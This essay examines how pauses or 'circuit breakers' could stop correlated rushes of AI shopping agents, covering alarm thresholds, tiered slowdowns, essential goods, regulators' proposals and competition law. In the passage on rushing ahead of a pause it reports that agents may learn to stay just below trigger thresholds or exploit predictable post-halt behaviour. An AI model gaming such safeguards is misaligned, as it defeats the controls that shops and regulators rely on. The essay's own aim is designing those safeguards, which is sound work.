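The obvious trigger for a shopping pause is an unusually high number of orders, but the threshold is hard to choose. If 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance of buying a product in a given hour, they place 1,000 orders an hour on average. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 31 orders, so an alarm set at 1,157, five standard deviations above average, would sound less than once in a million hours.

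Now suppose the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.01. The standard deviation rises to about 995, as the variance formula showed, and 1,157 orders becomes an ordinary result. How often the alarm sounds depends on how demand varies. In a *beta-binomial model*, all the agents share a probability of buying, which changes every hour according to a bell-shaped or lopsided curve called a beta distribution. Each agent then decides independently with that hour's probability. The curve for this example has parameters

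α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.99 and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 98.01,

where p is the average probability and ρ the correlation, both 0.01. The alarm now sounds in about 32% of hours, or seven or eight times a day.

Even together, the average and the correlation don't determine how often the alarm sounds. In an earlier example with the same average and correlation, demand was about 900 orders in each of 99 periods and about 10,900 in the hundredth. The alarm would sound only in the hundredth, when a shop would want it to.

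| Pattern of demand | Average orders | Standard deviation | How often an alarm at 1,157 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 1,000 | 31 | Less than once in a million hours |
| Correlation 0.01, beta-binomial model | 1,000 | 995 | About 32 hours in 100 |
| Correlation 0.01, rare large rushes | 1,000 | 995 | 1 hour in 100 |

In the beta-binomial case, a designer who wanted only one alarm in a thousand hours would have to raise the threshold to about 6,800 orders. A shop with 2,000 units would sell out long before orders reached that level. Setting a sensible threshold therefore requires a long record of real demand, and a model update or a holiday sale could make that record misleading overnight.

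It makes more sense to compare orders with what sellers can supply. Five thousand orders for air purifiers do no harm if shops have 20,000 in stock, while 1,100 orders are too many if they have 500. An alarm could sound when orders at the rate of the last ten minutes would use up all the stock within an hour. With 20,000 purifiers available, the threshold would be about 3,334 orders in ten minutes.

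Monitoring orders would not reveal every failure. The price of a book about flies once reached $23.7 million without a sale, so a system for detecting price spirals should compare the listed price with the last price anyone paid. To detect a runaway chain, it should count repeated transactions between the same parties.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose watching for broader signals in an economy of AI agents, such as rapid growth in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource. Reid and colleagues, in their Gradient Institute report, suggest measuring how many agents switch between marketplaces and how closely their actions match. Matching actions are a useful warning but should not trigger a pause on their own, because a million agents can all choose the same well-stocked product without harming anyone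 but its competitors.

All these alarms respond only after orders arrive. If 90,000 agents are waiting for a pair of shoes to drop below $100, the rush may be over before the alarm sounds. The shop would have a warning before it cut the price if it knew how many agents had permission to buy below $100.

### Slowing agents before stopping them

The American market-wide circuit breaker is triggered by falls in the S&P 500, but shopping has no equivalent index. A rush on air purifiers would not justify stopping agents from buying bread. A sensible pause would therefore cover one product or a group of close substitutes across many sellers, more like a price-band pause in trading a single share than a halt of the whole stock market.

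A market-wide pause could also be the last step in a tiered response. Tomašev and colleagues propose starting with higher transaction costs or limits on requests for the fastest agents or the affected part of the market, and pausing all non-essential agent activity only as a last resort. Reid and colleagues similarly propose tiered circuit breakers that can slow agents down before pausing them.

For purifiers, the first step might limit how many orders each agent company can send per minute. If orders kept exceeding supply, agents could still choose a purifier but would need their users to confirm the purchase. Shops would stop accepting orders from agents only if that failed. People could still order for themselves throughout. The order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated share market similarly stopped the agents while other traders kept buying.

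This approach depends on shops being able to recognise agents. Most of the agent orders that Forter counted came through ordinary web pages, where an agent can look much like a person. If a pause affects only agents that identify themselves with a signature, those agents lose their place to agents that don't. Shops that want agents to identify themselves will have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed place in the queue when sales resume.

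Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay before each transaction, which would apply all the time, unlike a pause. The delay would matter little when someone switches energy supplier, because that takes days anyway, but it would make an agent useless for ordering a taxi.

A fixed delay also postpones a rush without shrinking it. If 100,000 agents decide to buy at 9:00 and each must wait 15 minutes, the shop gets 100,000 orders at 9:15. On its own, the delay would mostly annoy people. But if the shop can see the pending orders during the wait, it can tell most of the agents that the product will run out, and they can cancel.

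### Medicine, food and other urgent purchases

Essential goods are the hardest case for any pause. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause, but whether an item is essential depends on who wants it and when. An air purifier is usually a convenience, but it is a medical need for someone with asthma during a wildfire.

A pause that exempts essential goods won't protect the products whose shortages do the most harm, but a pause that covers them may stop someone from getting medicine in time. It would be better to keep sales open and limit quantities, so that each household can buy one pack of infant formula but an agent can't collect six from different shops. To enforce that limit, shops would have to recognise when orders come from the same household, which would involve some loss of privacy.

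Leaving human orders open during a pause helps only people who can easily place them. Someone who is blind, or too ill to compare shops, may rely on an agent and would need another way to order, such as a telephone line or an agent with an exemption. People who don't need exemptions would apply for them too, so somebody would have to check who qualifies.

### How buying could resume

A trading halt gives new buyers time to arrive, but a 15-minute pause won't bring more purifiers to a warehouse. Shops could let the price rise until only 20,000 buyers remained, as in an auction, but few would want to during a wildfire.

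A pause can still reduce demand by giving people information. Suppose 50,000 agents are trying to buy 20,000 purifiers. During the pause, the sellers publish both figures and the agents ask their users whether they still want one. If half the users choose another model or decide to wait, 25,000 remain, and a lottery gives each an 80% chance instead of 40%. If there is enough stock and the problem was only an overloaded checkout, shops can assign return times, as in the earlier example with 10,000 agents.

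Bank deposits are more like shares in this respect. A pause on transfers could bring in the missing cash, because the bank would have time to borrow against its loans instead of selling them cheaply. But it would also stop people from paying rent or wages, and news of it would frighten depositors at similar banks.

Tomašev and colleagues would let the system resume fully only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That makes sense for a dangerous malfunction but could keep ordinary shoppers waiting for hours while experts investigated. A shopping pause would be easier to tolerate if it had a short time limit that only a named official could extend.

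### Rushing ahead of the pause and buying elsewhere

A known threshold could produce a magnet effect, in which agents rush to order before an expected pause. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading, warns that agents may also learn to stay just below a threshold or exploit what predictably follows a halt. For limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger conditions secret so that agents can't game them.

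Keeping the rule secret would also give people a reason to act early, because, as with the improvised halts of 1987, they couldn't tell when a pause would come. Shops could instead publish the rule and put every order from the half hour before a pause into the same lottery as the orders placed during it, so that buyers would gain nothing by rushing. Some honest buyers would then lose a purifier they thought they had secured, so shops would have to warn buyers that orders were provisional.

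Agents can also move to sellers that the pause doesn't cover. Suppose the participating shops usually receive 80% of orders, and 10,000 agents suddenly want the same product. Without a pause, 8,000 go to those shops and 2,000 go elsewhere. If the participating shops stop selling and half of those 8,000 agents buy elsewhere, the other sellers get 6,000 orders instead of 2,000. These sellers are also likely to be smaller and have less stock.

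When a main European exchange halts trading in a share, investors tend to wait for its auction instead of trading elsewhere. Shoppers have no similar reason to wait, because an air purifier from another shop works just as well. So leakage, where buying or trading moves elsewhere, is probably a bigger problem for a shopping pause than for a trading halt.

A pause that covers most agents may not be enough either. In Wang and Saxena's simulated share market, a rule made agents wait for a second news source, but in one test it missed a random quarter of the 800 agents. Those 200 or so agents were enough for the false headline to still crash the market in 80% to 100% of runs. Similarly, the effect on a small shop depends on how many agents can still order, not on the percentage the pause has stopped.

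### What central banks and governments have proposed

Regulators have considered market-wide pauses for AI trading, but so far not for AI shopping. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Breeden suggested using simulations to explore possible controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown".

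On commerce, Breeden instead asked how users would securely give agents consent, especially for a series of transactions, and how the law would settle disputes and assign liability for mistakes or fraud. Another concern was that AI companies and payment systems would each develop their own protocols and shut others out. The questions about consent and liability concern whether a particular purchase was valid, but a correlated demand spike can consist entirely of valid purchases.

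Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

The Bank of England had already begun to study how AI agents might sell together in a crisis. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge in April that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was also considering consumers' agents. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee thought agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked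 as intended.

The committee judged that important financial functions still made limited use of such agents. In an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of financial firms that answered the full survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions between them.

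The UK Treasury's plans are mostly about payments and important suppliers. Breeden mentioned in her speech a forthcoming Treasury consultation on how payment services rules should adapt to payments by AI agents. In April, Treasury minister Lucy Rigby expected the government to decide during 2026 which technology companies to designate as *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the designation powers were "sitting unused".

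The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, has moved towards regulating consumers' agents. In July, its *The Mills Review* argued that as people and firms delegated more to AI, the risks would shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole system. By October, the regulator was planning rules on agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Its November guidance focused on agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing, and reminded companies that some of these services need authorisation (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

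The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, called on financial institutions in June to create safeguards against AI risks, as PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported. Its 12 practices for responsible use cover areas including management oversight, testing and incident response. These practices should make individual firms safer, but they don't give anyone a way to pause all the firms' agents together.

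American legislators have focused on bank runs. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary of a December 2025 congressional hearing, reports that several members raised the danger and speakers urged regulators to study it. No bill to pause purchasing agents appears to have followed.

### Who can see a rush across many shops?

A pause based on total demand needs someone who can measure it. The table shows what four kinds of company typically know.

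| Company | What it can see | What it can stop by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Its own orders and stock | Sales in its own shop |
| Agent supplier, such as Meta | Its users' requests, including purchases not yet made | Its own agents |
| Payment company, such as Stripe | Payments to many shops | Payments that it handles |
| Fraud-screening firm, such as Forter | Orders at the shops it serves | Orders that those shops let it reject |

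Agent suppliers know what people have asked for before a shop receives an order. If Forter's figures are typical, Meta, xAI and OpenAI together could see about 90% of agents' orders. They would still need the shops to tell them how much stock was left.

Payment companies see a purchase later and with less detail. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. The bank may also see only the shop's name and the total, so it could not tell a rush on one purifier from a busy day for the whole shop.

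These problems are manageable within a single marketplace, because the operator can see orders, stock and prices from many sellers and can make a pause part of its terms. Reid and colleagues contrast such shared environments with the open internet, where no platform sits between all the participants. Nobody there can see enough to detect a rush or is responsible for stopping one.

### Who could order a pause, and could rivals agree to one?

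A shop can stop its own sales, and an agent supplier can pause its own agents if its terms with users allow it. No existing financial or AI regulation clearly gives an authority the power to order a pause across all shops.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws that come closest. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its own resilience, test scenarios and run incident management exercises. These duties could be useful for an AI company whose agents move bank deposits, but a toy shortage would not meet the test for designation. The duties are also meant to keep a service running rather than pause it.

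The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems it classifies as high-risk to suspend a system when they have reason to think it may pose risks. Ordinary shopping agents are unlikely to be classified this way. The duty also falls on each organisation separately, so it would not produce a coordinated pause.

Reed and colleagues argue that AI systems need supervision while they are operating, possibly with authority to suspend them. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA develop its own AI-based supervision, which could detect patterns that no single firm would notice. That is a plausible route to a pause for deposits and payments. But the FCA does not usually oversee supermarkets and ticket sellers, and many agent suppliers are foreign companies whose governments may object to British orders.

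If no authority can order a pause, companies might agree on one themselves, but competition law in the United States, the EU and the UK generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict sales or coordinate prices. A joint pause restricts sales by design, even if its purpose is to prevent a shortage. Sellers could also use shared data on one another's current orders and stock to raise prices together.

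American exchanges compete with one another, but they halt share trading together under an SEC-approved plan. Agent suppliers and shops have no comparable arrangement. Reid and colleagues conclude that companies on different platforms lack both a forum for organising a joint halt and legal cover for acting together. They add that it is unclear what protection a company would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone else's business.

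Under a less risky arrangement, companies would send order and stock figures to an independent body, which would publish only a warning that demand for a product was outrunning supply. Each company would then decide for itself whether to slow its agents or limit sales. This avoids an agreement to stop selling and keeps rivals' figures private, though companies would still want guidance from competition authorities before joining. But a company could ignore the warning, and one that kept its agents buying while the others waited would get more of the purifiers for its users.
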